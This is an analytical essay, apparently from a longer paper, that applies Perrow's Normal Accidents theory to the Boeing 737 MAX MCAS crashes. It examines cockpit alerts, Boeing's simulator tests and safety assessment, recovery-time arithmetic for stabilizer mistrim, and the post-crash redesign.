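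The false reading also disrupted a feedback loop. Lowering the nose normally reduces the angle of attack, which ends the activation, but it could not correct the false reading from a faulty vane. To a pilot who did not know the rule, the aircraft seemed to respond to each correction and then undo it.

Control parameters also interacted, because retracting the flaps, a routine step after take-off, made MCAS available. Extending them again stopped MCAS, but on Lion Air 610 smaller automatic inputs continued, which made this effect harder to notice.

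The crews' information about the vane was indirect, because they had to infer the fault from speeds and altitudes that the computers had calculated partly from its readings. According to JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the pilots' main display showed the angle of attack only if the airline had asked for that option.

The other two indicators fit poorly. Physical closeness between parts did not cause the trouble to spread, and MCAS did not rely on a process that science only partly understands, since Boeing's engineers had written its short activation rule. Still, MCAS fits four of the six indicators, which is a lot for one function.

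Lemme counts 30 false high readings from angle-of-attack sensors over 18 years, across many Boeing models, with no significant incident until MCAS was involved. This is some evidence that pilots could cope with the sensor fault by itself, and that its combination with MCAS mattered more. However, MCAS both confused pilots and pushed the nose down forcefully, so we cannot tell from this record how much each contributed.

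### Why the alerts pointed elsewhere

The Lion Air 610 crew's first diagnosis, unreliable airspeed, was correct but incomplete. It kept the first officer busy with a checklist that did not deal with the stabilizer. The stick shaker misleadingly warned that the nose was too high when the danger was that MCAS was pushing it too low.

Piccard describes a habit that could explain why the crew did not change their response. Operators who face ambiguous signs make a tentative guess and act on it. If the first results fit, they forget that the guess was tentative, and later evidence against it puzzles them instead of showing them they were wrong. Nobody can confirm that this happened in the Lion Air cockpit, but the sequence of events on the voice recorder is consistent with it.

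The NTSB found that the combination of alerts did not prompt either accident crew to perform the runaway stabilizer procedure immediately when MCAS first activated. It cited research on emergencies in which competing alerts mentally overloaded people and narrowed their attention, so they responded late or in the wrong order. An FAA human factors team had warned in 1996 that, on some aircraft, the secondary warnings from a major failure could make the primary failure hard to identify.

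Alerts can have this effect even when no function is hidden. The NTSB compares the two accidents with Air France 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its pitot probes, which measure airspeed, became blocked. French investigators concluded that the crew could not quickly diagnose the blockage from the successive failure messages or connect the messages to the right procedure. So disclosing MCAS would not by itself have made the 737 MAX's alerts easy to interpret.

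The crews did have some signs of the real problem, because the trim wheels turned, the column became heavier and the nose dropped. In 2019 Boeing told the NTSB that these signs made an unintended stabilizer movement easy to recognise. The Denpasar crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise it, according to KNKT's final report, which Lemme quotes. The Lion Air 610 crew never recognised it.

The Lion Air crews needed to know that a single bad vane could cause a stall warning, disagreeing instruments and repeated nose-down trim. Knowing only that MCAS existed might not have told them this. A manual could have accurately described what MCAS does in a real near-stall and left pilots to work out what it would do with a false reading. The NTSB makes a similar point about design when it says that the crews "lacked tools to identify the most effective response". It recommended that the FAA develop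 standards for diagnostic systems that tell pilots which action to take first.

A US regulation already required alerts to help crews identify a problem and decide what to do, and to remain understandable when several appear together, but JATR found that Boeing had obtained exceptions from the current versions of some rules, including this one. Boeing reasoned that differences between the MAX and the previous 737 might confuse pilots. This concern is reasonable for pilots who move between the two models, but some pilots started directly on the MAX, including the first officer of Ethiopian Airlines 302.

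### The simulator tests and the fragmented safety assessment

Boeing had not put pilots in this situation, so it had no test results to support blaming the accident crews for their confusion. It rated the severity of possible MCAS failures partly from tests with pilots in an engineering simulator. According to the NTSB, Boeing created the failure by moving the simulated stabilizer at the same rate and for as long as MCAS would have. The trim wheel turned, the column forces increased, and the instruments showed the nose dropping.

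In Boeing's simulator tests, the stick shaker did not go off and the airspeed and altitude readings did not disagree, because Boeing had not simulated a faulty angle-of-attack vane. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to evaluate how pilots responded to the stabilizer movement, whatever the cause. Its safety report on the stabilizer trim system also left out these alerts.

Ignoring the cause of a failure is sensible if the cause does not affect how pilots respond. If only the trim motor fails, a moving stabilizer might be most of what the pilots notice. A false vane reading also sets off other alerts. Because Boeing's test ignored the cause, it covered only whether pilots could recognise a runaway stabilizer when it was the only problem.

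The tests were also milder than the real failure because they moved the stabilizer less. KNKT found that Boeing never simulated a false activation that moved the stabilizer the full 2.5 degrees allowed by the 2016 redesign. The simulated movement stopped at 0.6 degrees, the old limit for high speed. Boeing's engineers had concluded that failures at high speed were the critical case.

Boeing rated a false activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" hazard, meaning that it could reduce control or increase the crew's workload. Lemme argues that a "hazardous" rating would have required two sensors and two separate hardware paths. In his view, disagreeing instruments and a false stall warning are each a major hazard, but together they are probably hazardous even without MCAS, and with MCAS they proved catastrophic. He made this judgement after the crashes, when it was easier to make, but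 it identifies the step Boeing skipped, which was to rate the combination as well as each effect.

JATR, a review by the FAA, NASA and nine other civil aviation authorities, found that nobody had assessed the safety of MCAS as a complete function. The analyses were scattered across several documents, and Boeing had reused parts of its assessment of the previous 737 without evaluating them sufficiently. JATR also could not identify an independent group at Boeing that coordinated the safety analyses. Each team assessed the safety of the system it designed.

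Boeing used what it called a single and multiple failure analysis to study failures that spread from one system to another. For the angle-of-attack sensors, the engineers studied only what they considered the worst case, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave false readings. They had already rated this case as catastrophic, so they did not update the analysis when they added MCAS. They therefore did not examine how false readings from a single sensor would now affect the whole cockpit. JATR concluded that studying the worst case was inadequate for finding the hazards of a single sensor failure.

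The safety assessment also did not keep up with changes to the software. Boeing assessed MCAS at Revision C of its requirements, which included only high-speed values. It added the low-speed values in Revision D, during flight testing, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. JATR saw no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the MCAS software after Revision C.

The certification rules made this kind of gap more likely. Under the Changed Product Rule, which covers new versions of approved aircraft, a manufacturer has to show that the changed areas and the areas they affect comply, but it does not have to analyse every interaction across the whole aircraft. The stall warning and airspeed calculations came from the previous 737, while MCAS was new. JATR found that, under certain conditions, adding MCAS invalidated Boeing's assumptions about how crews would respond to a false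 angle-of-attack reading. Boeing had carried those assumptions over from earlier aircraft without formally validating them.

Missing documents do not prove that nobody thought about a problem, but the findings from JATR's document review agree with what Boeing told the NTSB about the simulator tests. Together they are strong evidence that Boeing did not anticipate how the alerts and MCAS would affect a crew dealing with both.

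### The case for a component failure

On a simpler description of the accidents, a sensor gave a false reading, MCAS responded as designed, and the stabilizer moved. On this description the crashes were component failure accidents, because Boeing had anticipated the sequence. Even Lemme, one of Boeing's harshest critics, writes that the company was "fully aware" that one bad sensor could trigger MCAS repeatedly. He also thinks Boeing considered every hazard that the Lion Air crew later met. It underestimated those hazards, which is different from failing to foresee them.

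The Fermi reactor accident supports this description. The loose sheet was missing from the blueprints, much as MCAS was missing from the manuals, and the operators had no clearly established procedure for such an event. Perrow still classified the accident as a component failure, so a hidden part and an unprepared crew are not enough to make an accident a system accident.

The Lion Air 610 accident involved several failures by Perrow's count, but that alone doesn't show that MCAS created unexpected interactions. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow counts faults in design, procedures, operators, supplies and the environment as failures, along with faults in equipment. The accident therefore involved failures of maintenance, design and procedures as well as a bad sensor. Most serious accidents would contain several failures if counted this generously. The Fermi accident, for example, also involved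 poor design and negligent construction.

Dulac and colleagues point out that accidents can happen when working parts interact in unsafe ways, although Perrow concentrated on parts that fail. This describes MCAS well, since the software did what its designers had specified. But they present such accidents as something Perrow's account leaves out, so their point is a reason to extend his theory rather than a way to classify the MCAS accidents within it.

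A better reply is that the objection traces the failure only as far as the stabilizer. Perrow's system includes the people who run it, and Piccard notes that Perrow sometimes treats an operator, such as a space shuttle pilot, as a subsystem. In the 737 MAX accidents, the vane's false reading affected both the stabilizer's position and the crew's ability to recognise the problem. Boeing had foreseen that a false reading could move the stabilizer, but it had not tested whether the resulting alerts could keep a crew from recognising a runaway.

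### Whose expectations count

Whether this makes the Lion Air 610 accident a system accident depends on whom the interaction had to surprise, and summaries of Perrow's theory differ on that point.

According to the summary of *Normal Accidents* on the Psych Safety website, the only criterion for a system accident is whether the designers anticipated the interaction. By that criterion, the classification of Lion Air 610 depends on how one describes the interaction. If it runs from the vane to the stabilizer, the designers anticipated it, and the crash was a component failure accident. If it also includes the effect of the alerts on the crew, the crash was a system accident. The wider description is better because Boeing's safety case relied on the crew as the main safeguard against a false activation.

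The answer is clearer from the operator's point of view. To the Lion Air 610 crew, the aircraft was interactively complex, regardless of what Boeing's engineers knew. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's summary of *Normal Accidents* describes complexity as a state in which no single operator can immediately foresee the consequences of an action. When the crew retracted the flaps for the second time, they could not have foreseen that this would bring back the repeated nose-down movements.

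On this reading, a manufacturer could make a simple machine complex by withholding its manual. Piccard's definition avoids this awkward consequence by limiting system accidents to those involving interactions that neither designers nor "properly trained operators" anticipate or understand. One could argue that the Lion Air pilots were not properly trained on the 737 MAX, since nobody had told them about MCAS, and that their surprise reveals a failure of training. But Boeing and the FAA had decided what training was proper, and the crews could not have known it was incomplete. If proper training means the training the regulator approved, the pilots' surprise counts under Piccard's definition.

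The useful test of whether an interaction was anticipated is whether the people responsible had in fact worked it out, not whether they could have. Perrow writes of interactions that designers, procedures or training "could not" anticipate. Read strictly, this would mean that MCAS involved no system accident, because Boeing could have anticipated the interaction by giving pilots a false vane reading in a simulator, as testers did after the Lion Air crash. But Perrow cannot have meant a reading that also excludes his own main example, Three Mile Island, where engineers could in principle have simulated closed valves together with a stuck relief valve.

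Perrow's two terms also have different criteria, which removes some of the disagreement. Interactive complexity depends mostly on what a system's operators can see and understand, while calling an event a system accident also depends on what the designers had foreseen. By these standards, the 737 MAX was interactively complex for the Lion Air crews, and the loss of Lion Air 610 was a system accident because Boeing had not worked out the combined effect either.

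The Denpasar flight had the same interaction but landed safely. According to an encyclopedia entry on *Normal Accidents*, an unexpected interaction of failures does not cause a normal accident if there is enough time to solve the problem. Complexity explains why both Lion Air crews were confused, but not why one had time to recover.

Ethiopian Airlines 302 is harder to classify. By March 2019, Boeing and the FAA had seen the Lion Air flight data, and the FAA's directive had linked a false angle-of-attack reading to repeated nose-down trim. Lemme thinks the data had already shown that Boeing's assumptions about pilots were wrong. The crew also recognized the trim problem and used the cutout switches. They may not have understood everything the vane affected, since they tried to engage an autopilot that relied on the same false data. But the effect of a false reading on a crew was no longer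 a surprise to the designers. By Perrow's test, the second crash was closer to a component failure accident than the first, although MCAS itself had not changed.

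## Tight coupling: did MCAS leave time to recover?

Tight coupling might explain why the Denpasar crew recovered and the crew of Lion Air 610 did not, because it concerns how long a crew has to act and what they can still do in that time.

### Perrow's definition and its indicators

Perrow defines tight coupling early in his book, in a passage quoted in *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022). A system is tightly coupled if its processes run very fast and nobody can turn them off, if nobody can isolate the failed parts from the rest, or if there is no other way to keep the work going safely. A disturbance then spreads "quickly and irretrievably for at least some time". Operators and safety systems may make it worse, because for a while nobody knows what the problem is.

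Later in the book Perrow lists the tendencies that distinguish tightly coupled systems from loosely coupled ones:

| | Tight coupling | Loose coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The process cannot wait | The process can wait |
| Order of steps | Fixed | Changeable |
| Ways to reach the goal | One | Several |
| Slack in supplies, equipment and staff | Little | Some |
| Buffers and backups | Only those the designers built in | Also whatever happens to be at hand |
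| Substitutes for supplies, equipment and staff | Few, and planned in advance | Often available by luck |

Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* gives the university as an example of loose coupling. Somebody can stand in for an absent teacher or dean, and the university can delay or withdraw a mistaken decision. According to the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's summary of *Normal Accidents*, hospitals are the only health care organisations that Perrow would call tightly coupled, because a process must finish within a certain time once it has begun.

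Coupling is a matter of degree, and even a tightly coupled system may allow some improvisation. At Three Mile Island, the staff kept coolant moving with two pumps that were not designed to cool the core. One soon failed under the radiation, but the other ran for days.

Tight coupling depends on how fast trouble develops compared with how fast people can respond, not on speed alone. A household circuit breaker cuts the current in a fraction of a second, but little is lost while the lights are off, and anyone can switch it back on. Dough rises slowly, but it will spoil if the oven breaks and the repair takes a day. Perrow's chart includes bread-making among the tightly coupled processes.

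Programmers use "coupling" differently. O'Reilly's *Managing Coupling*, an extract from a software engineering textbook, quotes a definition of it as "the degree of interdependence between software modules". This definition doesn't involve time, so two programs can be tightly coupled even if they run once a month, with a week to check the results.

Dulac and colleagues define tight coupling much as programmers do: each part is tightly linked to many others, so a change in one rapidly affects the others. They conclude that tight coupling leads to interactive complexity. By this definition, the 737 MAX was tightly coupled simply because one vane fed the stall warning, the airspeed calculation and MCAS. But Perrow describes a dam as tightly coupled and linear. A failure in one part of a dam spreads to others, and everyone can understand what is happening. It is therefore better to treat the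 shared vane as a source of complexity, and to ask separately how much time its failure left for recovery.

The definition of tight coupling also risks being circular. *when accidents are normal*, an online summary of the theory, states that tight coupling "prevents operators from intervening or halting the escalation". If this were the whole definition, every crash would prove tight coupling, since the operators failed to stop it. An analyst can avoid this by separately estimating the recovery window and the time a crew needs to recognise the fault, stop it and undo its effects. The recovery window runs from the start of a fault to the point after which nobody can prevent its harm. The crew's slack is the recovery window minus the time the crew needs.

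### The column switch

Lemme explains on Satcom Guru that on earlier 737s, pulling the control column back past a certain point triggered a switch that stopped the trim motor, which ended a nose-down runaway. A matching switch stopped a nose-up runaway when the pilot pushed. Boeing had used these column cutout switches since the 707, its first jet airliner. They are separate from the hand-operated cutout switches between the seats.

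The column switch stopped the stabilizer and limited the mistrim, so the pilot always had some pull left. If engineers set the switch to trip at half of the column's travel, for example, the motor stops when the pilot is using half of the available pull to hold the nose up, and the other half remains for manoeuvring. The mistrim is the same however fast the motor was running and whatever set it off. The pilot only has to pull back, which is instinctive, and doesn't need to follow a checklist or diagnose the fault.

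MCAS was meant to act while a pilot was pulling the nose up towards a stall. The switch stopped the motor whenever the pilot pulled, which would have disabled MCAS, so Boeing had the flight-control computer override the switch while MCAS was running. In Perrow's terms, Boeing removed a buffer that its designers had built in, and pilots in flight have few chances to improvise another.

The record of the older speed trim function suggests that this buffer mattered. On the 757 and 747-400, speed trim used two inputs and two processors, but on the 737 it depended on a single channel, as MCAS did. The 737 version still ran for more than thirty years without a significant problem. Lemme attributes this to the column switches, which limited the harm from any malfunction. MCAS also moved the stabilizer faster than speed trim did, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the switches.

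With the switch bypassed, the pilot was the remaining protection. JATR found that Boeing had relied on pilot action before it considered eliminating the hazard or adding design protections, and that this went against Boeing's own instructions for safe design. The design therefore depended on the crew's response time.

### Three, four and ten seconds

The original limit on MCAS, 0.6 degrees of stabilizer movement, was a buffer. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees a second, so it would have reached that limit and stopped after about 2.2 seconds, even if the pilots did nothing. After the redesign of March 2016, the limit ranged from 0.65 degrees at high speed to 2.5 degrees at low speed, where an activation could last just over 9 seconds.

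One degree of stabilizer movement is one unit on the cockpit scale, so a single MCAS activation at low speed produces a mistrim of 0.27 × *t* units after *t* seconds, up to a maximum of 2.5. Undoing it takes longer, because the pilots' electric trim moves the stabilizer at only 0.2 degrees a second with the flaps retracted.

| MCAS runs for | Mistrim | Electric trim needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|
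| 3 seconds | 0.8 units | 4 seconds |
| 4 seconds | 1.1 units | 5.4 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 2.5 units (the limit) | 12.5 seconds |

The pilot must therefore trim for about 1.35 seconds to undo each second of MCAS. These figures agree well with the flight recorder data. The first activation on Ethiopian Airlines 302 lasted 9 seconds, which should have moved the stabilizer 2.4 units; it actually moved 2.5. When MCAS activated again for about 7 seconds, the captain needed 9 seconds of trim to return the stabilizer to where it had been.

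The three-second row corresponds to a US certification rule. An aircraft must remain manoeuvrable with the mistrim from three seconds of trim movement at the normal rate, and the pilot must be able to pull out of a dive with no more than 125 pounds of force. Boeing used the pilots' trim rate of 0.2 degrees a second, which gives 0.6 units of mistrim. JATR observed that Boeing did not use the MCAS rate, although a failure could move the stabilizer that fast. The MCAS rate would have raised the test value by about a third.

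The four-second row reflects Boeing's assumption that pilots would take one second to notice the nose dropping in a runaway and three to respond. On the older 737, they responded by pulling the column. On the MAX, they also had to use the electric trim switches, but Boeing still allowed only three seconds for both actions.

This assumption explains how Boeing could quadruple the limit without changing the hazard rating. If pilots stop MCAS within four seconds, the stabilizer moves about 1.1 units, so raising the limit from 1.5 to 2.5 matters only if they take longer. Boeing's engineers used this reasoning when they decided that three seconds of movement at low speed would not reach the new limit and that no new simulator test was necessary.

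JATR traced the three-second figure to guidance from 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. It doubted that the figure still suited crews who had learned to trust reliable automation. The four-second assumption was in guidance for test pilots, who fly to find faults, but manufacturers used it to predict how airline pilots would respond. JATR recommended that the FAA check that the value was conservative.

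Boeing had evidence that four seconds was optimistic, because the test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in the simulator in 2012. By the arithmetic in the table, a pilot that slow would face the full 2.5 units of mistrim, more than four times what Boeing used to show compliance. The test came before the redesign, when MCAS worked only at high speed, so its catastrophic outcome does not show that a 10-second response would be fatal at low speed. Both Lion Air crews survived first activations of about 10 seconds.

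### Reacting is faster than recognising

The Lion Air crews reacted about as fast as Boeing had assumed. According to KNKT, whose findings Lemme quotes, the pilots on both flights pulled on the column within 2 to 3 seconds and then trimmed away the force. But the Denpasar crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise that they had a runaway stabilizer.

On the previous 737, that pull would have tripped the column switch and stopped the runaway. With the switch bypassed, reflex was no longer enough, and the pilots had to diagnose the problem or at least take a second action immediately after the pull.

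The NTSB lists four assumptions behind Boeing's tests. The first was that pilots would readily recognise an uncommanded input and could counter it by moving the controls normally, without a special procedure. The second was that doing so would take no exceptional skill or strength. The third was that pilots would immediately trim away any heavy force on the column, and the fourth was that they would follow the memorised procedures. FAA guidance supported the third by treating the forces after a failure as brief, on the assumption that pilots would remove them at once.

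On Ethiopian Airlines 302, the captain began to trim about 3 seconds after the first activation ended, or 12 seconds after it began, and trimmed for only about 2 seconds. The NTSB found that the pilots' responses differed across the three flights and that none matched Boeing's assumptions. Three flights are a small sample, but they are the only known cases of a false activation in airline service, and Boeing's rating depended on the assumptions holding nearly every time.

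### How mistrim accumulates

Boeing had assumed that pilots would fully retrim after each activation. If a pilot returned the stabilizer only part of the way, the next activation added to the remaining mistrim. The pilot's trimming also set up that next activation, because MCAS could restart five seconds after the trimming stopped. A one-second tap on the switch therefore recovered 0.2 units and allowed MCAS to move the stabilizer another 2.5 units nose-down. This fits Perrow's remark that operators can make things worse without knowing it.

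Limiting each activation therefore did not limit the total. According to Lemme, Boeing acknowledged this in its 6 November 2018 bulletin to airlines. He calls its statement that MCAS had unlimited authority a remarkable admission.

In the last minute of Lion Air 610, four MCAS inputs ran for a total of 23 seconds against about 10 seconds of nose-up trim, and stabilizer trim fell by 5.1 units in less than fifty seconds.

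After the crash, investigators had pilots feel the column forces in a simulator. One full activation already required a strong pull. After two, with no nose-up trim to restore the stabilizer, one participant called the column "too heavy". Two full activations take about 25 seconds, including a tap on the trim switch and the five-second pause between them. As a rough lower estimate, a crew at low speed that pulls on the column but hardly trims has that long to recover.

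Pilots also lose strength as they tire. Ethiopian Airlines 302's pilots held an average force of 94 pounds for two and a half minutes. That is less than the 125 pounds in the certification rule, but the rule concerns a short recovery from a dive, and the FAA's guidance assumed that such forces would not last.

If the crew disconnects the motor, they can remove the remaining mistrim only with the hand wheel. JATR found that the force needed to turn the wheel grows with both speed and mistrim. The wheel has to tilt the stabilizer against air pressure that rises with roughly the square of the airspeed. Pulling on the column makes the wheel even harder to turn, because the raised elevator adds to the load on the stabilizer. The wheel is therefore hardest to turn when the crew needs it most, with a large mistrim and increasing speed. Ethiopian Airlines 302 had already passed its maximum operating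 speed when the first officer tried to turn the wheel.

The order of the steps therefore mattered, which is one of the tendencies Perrow lists. A crew that trimmed fully and then used the cutout switches was safe, but one that used the switches first locked in the mistrim. JATR recommended that the FAA adequately emphasize trimming electrically first and allow for crews who get the order wrong. The FAA's emergency directive of November 2018 said only that pilots "can" use electric trim before moving the switches, and Lemme thinks it should have instructed them to. He also notes that Boeing's message to airlines on 10 November gave MCAS's rate and limit, but did not mention that pulling on the column would no longer stop the stabilizer, or that pilots had to trim quickly.

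### The objection that the crews had time

MCAS fails one of Perrow's tests for tight coupling, that there should be only one way to reach the goal. Pilots could stop it with the trim switches on the control wheel, the cutout switches, or a firm grip on the hand wheel, and extending the flaps disabled it. It is also hard to call MCAS unforgiving when crews could keep flying for several minutes while confused. Lion Air 610's captain countered more than twenty inputs over about six minutes, and the aircraft was still near 5,000 feet when he handed over the controls. The Denpasar crew needed nearly four minutes to recognise the problem and still flew on to Jakarta.

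This objection is right about the hardware. After each full correction, the Lion Air aircraft was almost back to where it started, so MCAS did not steadily use up the time left to recover while the captain was flying. But he had those six minutes only because he kept trimming. Lion Air 610 could not go unattended for longer than one activation, so it was not loosely coupled in Perrow's sense.

The crew's attention was also limited, because the two pilots had a checklist and radio calls to handle. On the Denpasar flight, a third pilot spotted the trim problem. The 737 MAX was not designed to need him, and he was aboard by luck. Perrow counts spare staff who are available by luck as a mark of loose coupling. The same aircraft therefore had different amounts of slack on two flights a day apart.

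Both Lion Air crews were short of time mainly because they did not know what they were facing. A crew that recognised a false activation could have trimmed for about twelve seconds and then moved the cutout switches before MCAS started again. Even if this had taken half a minute, it would have been well within the time both crews had.

Ethiopian Airlines 302 is the harder test because its crew did use the cutout switches, about forty seconds after MCAS first activated. The NTSB complained that the Ethiopian investigators neglected human performance, which bears on how much time the crew had. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* acknowledges that mistakes in design and certification created the conditions for the crash, but reports that some people involved in the investigation thought the pilots' performance played an even greater role. The NTSB and its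 French counterpart, the BEA, also objected that the final report ignored or suppressed information from both flight recorders.

The rates in the table partly support these critics, since the crew had slack that they did not use. When the captain stopped trimming, the stabilizer was 2.3 units below its position before the first activation. Holding the switch for another 12 seconds would have brought it back, and MCAS could not have acted while he held the switch or for five seconds afterwards. The crew also left the engines near take-off power, so the aircraft kept accelerating and the wheel became harder to turn.

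Still, a crew could use that slack only by trimming for long enough, moving the cutout switches within the next five seconds, and controlling the speed. They had about a minute to do this, while pulling on the column with about 90 pounds of force with the stick shaker active. Perrow warns that the operator's correct choice becomes clear only after an accident. Criticism of the pilots is also compatible with criticism of the design. In 2019 the NTSB had itself asked the FAA to re-examine what manufacturers assume about pilots, because the accident crews had not behaved as Boeing expected.

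The coupling of the 737 MAX tightened during these flights. In the first half-minute, an informed crew had several ways to recover and enough time to use one. Once the stabilizer was badly out of trim, its motor was disconnected and the plane was over its speed limit, even a well-informed crew would have had very few options left. In his example of a job seeker who misses an interview, Perrow writes that "the system is suddenly more tightly coupled than we had realized". His chart gives each industry a fixed position, which suits a dam better than an aircraft, whose slack depends on its speed, altitude and stabilizer position.

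Even so, MCAS reduced the slack for informed pilots too. A pilot of the previous 737 could stop a runaway by pulling back on the column, and the column switch would limit the mistrim. A MAX pilot who knew everything about MCAS and responded in four seconds would still have had to stop it with a separate action and then trim for about another five seconds. This loss of slack is modest for a pilot who responds on time, but it grows with every second of delay until the stabilizer reaches its limit.

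## Both or neither: how concealment links the two dimensions

MCAS fits most of Perrow's indicators of interactive complexity, and it made coupling tighter by leaving pilots less slack than they had on the previous 737. Hiding a function may link the two properties, because people who do not understand a fault lose time working it out. But the properties are independent on Perrow's chart, so they could also have done harm separately.

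### The recovery condition

To recover from a fault, a crew has to notice that something is wrong, understand it well enough to choose a response, and carry out that response. They succeed if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < recovery window

This inequality is a simplification for comparing the MCAS flights, not Perrow's own formula. It treats his two dimensions as amounts of time. Interactive complexity lengthens the left side, mainly by adding to the time to understand, and tight coupling shortens the recovery window. Concealment adds to the time to understand. It can also add to the time to notice, if nobody can tell that the function is running, and to the time to act, if nobody knows how to stop it.

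With MCAS, these times affected one another. The mistrim grew while MCAS ran unopposed, and pilots needed about 1.35 seconds of electric trim to undo each second of movement. During a low-speed activation, each second of confusion therefore delayed recovery by 2.35 seconds, until MCAS reached its limit after about nine seconds.

The recovery window also depended on what the crew did. The captain of Lion Air 610 kept it open for six minutes by trimming, without knowing what he was trimming against. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines 302 shortened their window by letting the aircraft accelerate, which made the hand wheel harder to turn.

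Coupling can in turn affect understanding. The Denpasar crew saw the stabilizer move by itself several times before they recognised the problem, so the repetition was part of their evidence. If a single movement had done all the damage, they would have had no earlier movements to compare it with.

Interactive complexity and tight coupling are still separate properties of a design. An engineer can slow a function down without telling anyone, or document it fully and leave it just as fast. But during an emergency that involves a hidden function, operators use up slack trying to work out what is happening, and having less slack prolongs their confusion.

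Response times also vary from crew to crew. Shepardson, in a September 2019 Reuters report, quoted Dana Schulze, who directed the NTSB's aviation safety office, as saying that machines fail in the same way under the same conditions but humans do not. Boeing's two test pilots, for example, had very different response times in the 2012 simulator test. A design is therefore safe only if a slow crew can meet the condition too. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee that investigated Boeing, said that a properly trained pilot should be able to fly an airliner safely "on his or her worst day".

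### Four imaginary aircraft

Suppose four aircraft each get the same false reading from one vane, which triggers an automatic function that pushes the nose down. Two of the crews know about the function and have practised stopping it, and the other two have not been told about it. In each pair, one aircraft has a function as fast as MCAS, which leaves the crew a minute to recover, and the other has a slow one, which leaves them ten minutes.

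The other numbers are illustrative, but the flights suggest plausible values. Suppose an uninformed crew needs 220 seconds to recognise the problem, as the Denpasar crew did, and an informed crew needs 10. Either crew then needs 30 seconds to trim and disconnect the motor.

| Aircraft | Time to notice and understand | Time to act | Recovery window | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed and slow | 10 s | 30 s | 600 s | 560 s |
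| Hidden and slow | 220 s | 30 s | 600 s | 350 s |
| Disclosed and fast | 10 s | 30 s | 60 s | 20 s |
| Hidden and fast | 220 s | 30 s | 60 s | −190 s |

Only the aircraft whose function is both hidden and fast crashes. Either telling its pilots about the function or slowing the function down would have saved it. This is the best argument for answering "both". Each property was necessary for the crash, so it makes no sense to ask what share each one caused.

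The result depends on the numbers. If the fast function left only 30 seconds, the informed crew would crash as well. If the slow function gave no sign that it was running, the time to notice it would have no upper limit, and ten minutes might not be enough. The informed crew of the fast aircraft has only 20 seconds to spare, which a radio call or a misplaced checklist could use up.

Both Lion Air flights belong in the last row of the table, yet the flight from Denpasar landed. The table uses a fixed window of one minute, but on both flights the pilots restarted the window each time they corrected the mistrim. The Denpasar crew also had a third pilot to help them recognise the problem. On Lion Air 610, the window ran out after the captain handed over the controls, because the first officer trimmed much less than the captain had.

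Ethiopian Airlines 302 would belong in the third row if its crew had been fully informed, so its value as a test depends on what Boeing and the regulators had told pilots before the flight.

### What pilots knew by March 2019

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent operators a bulletin on 6 November 2018, the FAA issued its emergency directive the next day, and Boeing sent airlines a message about MCAS on 10 November. *Boeing's 737 MAX 8 Disasters*, an MIT Sloan teaching case (Sterman and Quinn, 2023), quotes the bulletin. Boeing warned that false angle-of-attack data could push the nose down repeatedly "until the related system is deactivated", but did not name the system in that passage.

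| What a pilot needed to know | What Boeing or the FAA had told airlines by March 2019 | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| That MCAS existed | Boeing described it in the message of 10 November | A description in the pilots' manuals |
| That it was acting on a false reading | The FAA listed symptoms, including a growing nose-down force | An alert specific to MCAS |
| How much it could do | Boeing gave its rate and limit, and said that the movement could repeat | That pulling on the column would not stop it, and that a test pilot who took more than ten seconds had found the outcome catastrophic |
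| How to stop it | The FAA told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off | A firm instruction to trim fully first, and practice |

The lack of practice is the most serious gap if van Paassen and colleagues are right that pilots learn to recognise such a pattern only in a simulator. Regulators around the world, including Ethiopia's, ordered operators to pass on Boeing's instructions but, according to Aviation Week, did not order formal training. The day after the second crash, the FAA (2019) notified foreign authorities that it had held simulator sessions to verify the procedures in its directive, though it expected pilots to learn them from written instructions.

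The Ethiopian pilots' earlier training did not fill the gap. According to AeroInside's report on the Ethiopian findings, both had trained in line with Boeing's guidelines. In their stall exercises, they began the recovery by disconnecting the autopilot when the stick shaker started. Boeing's training manual had no guidance on practising with the autopilot already off, or on a stall warning during departure. On Flight 302, the stall warning came during departure with the autopilot off, and the captain tried three times to switch it on.

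The aircraft had not changed either. Sterman and Quinn report that Boeing vice president Mike Sinnett first promised a redesign of MCAS in "maybe six weeks-ish", and that Boeing had not finished it by March 2019. The FAA's (2020) summary of the review that returned the 737 MAX to service describes the emergency directive as an interim action.

The two crashes show roughly what partial disclosure achieved, since the aircraft had not changed between them. The Ethiopian crew moved the cutout switches about forty seconds after the first activation, far sooner than the uninformed Denpasar crew, while the crew of Lion Air 610 never moved them. This would fit with disclosure helping crews understand the problem sooner, although three crews are too few to be sure. The Ethiopian crew failed at the next step because they disconnected the trim motor before trimming out the nose-down setting.

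Investigators still disagree about whether that crew could have recovered. Aviation Week quotes the NTSB's view that a crew could have recovered despite the nose-down inputs by managing the event properly under the existing procedures. According to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023), the Ethiopian investigators blamed Boeing alone and called the dive "unrecoverable". Both sides could be right about different moments, since the aircraft was probably recoverable when MCAS first activated but almost certainly not after the fourth activation three minutes later.

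The French investigators (BEA, 2023) accepted the Ethiopian analysis of MCAS but objected to the Ethiopian treatment of the crew's performance, mainly between the failure of the vane and the first MCAS activation. In those 76 seconds the crew retracted the flaps, which made MCAS available, and kept trying to engage an autopilot that was using false data. Even before MCAS had moved anything, their actions could affect how long they would have to recover.

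### What the redesign changed

The FAA approved a redesigned MCAS on 18 November 2020, after a review of more than 22 months. Most of the changes affect one of Perrow's dimensions more than the other.

| Change | Effect on interactive complexity | Effect on coupling |
|---|---|---|
| The computers compare both vanes | A single false reading no longer moves the stabilizer | Isolates the failed part |
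| MCAS activates once per high-angle event | Pilots' trimming no longer sets off the next activation | Mistrim no longer builds up |
| MCAS stops at a limit that depends on the stabilizer's position | Little | Pilots can keep control with the column alone |
| Each flight-control computer checks the other's trim commands | Little | Stops a false command without the crew |
| An angle-of-attack disagreement alert works on every aircraft | Makes the fault visible | None |
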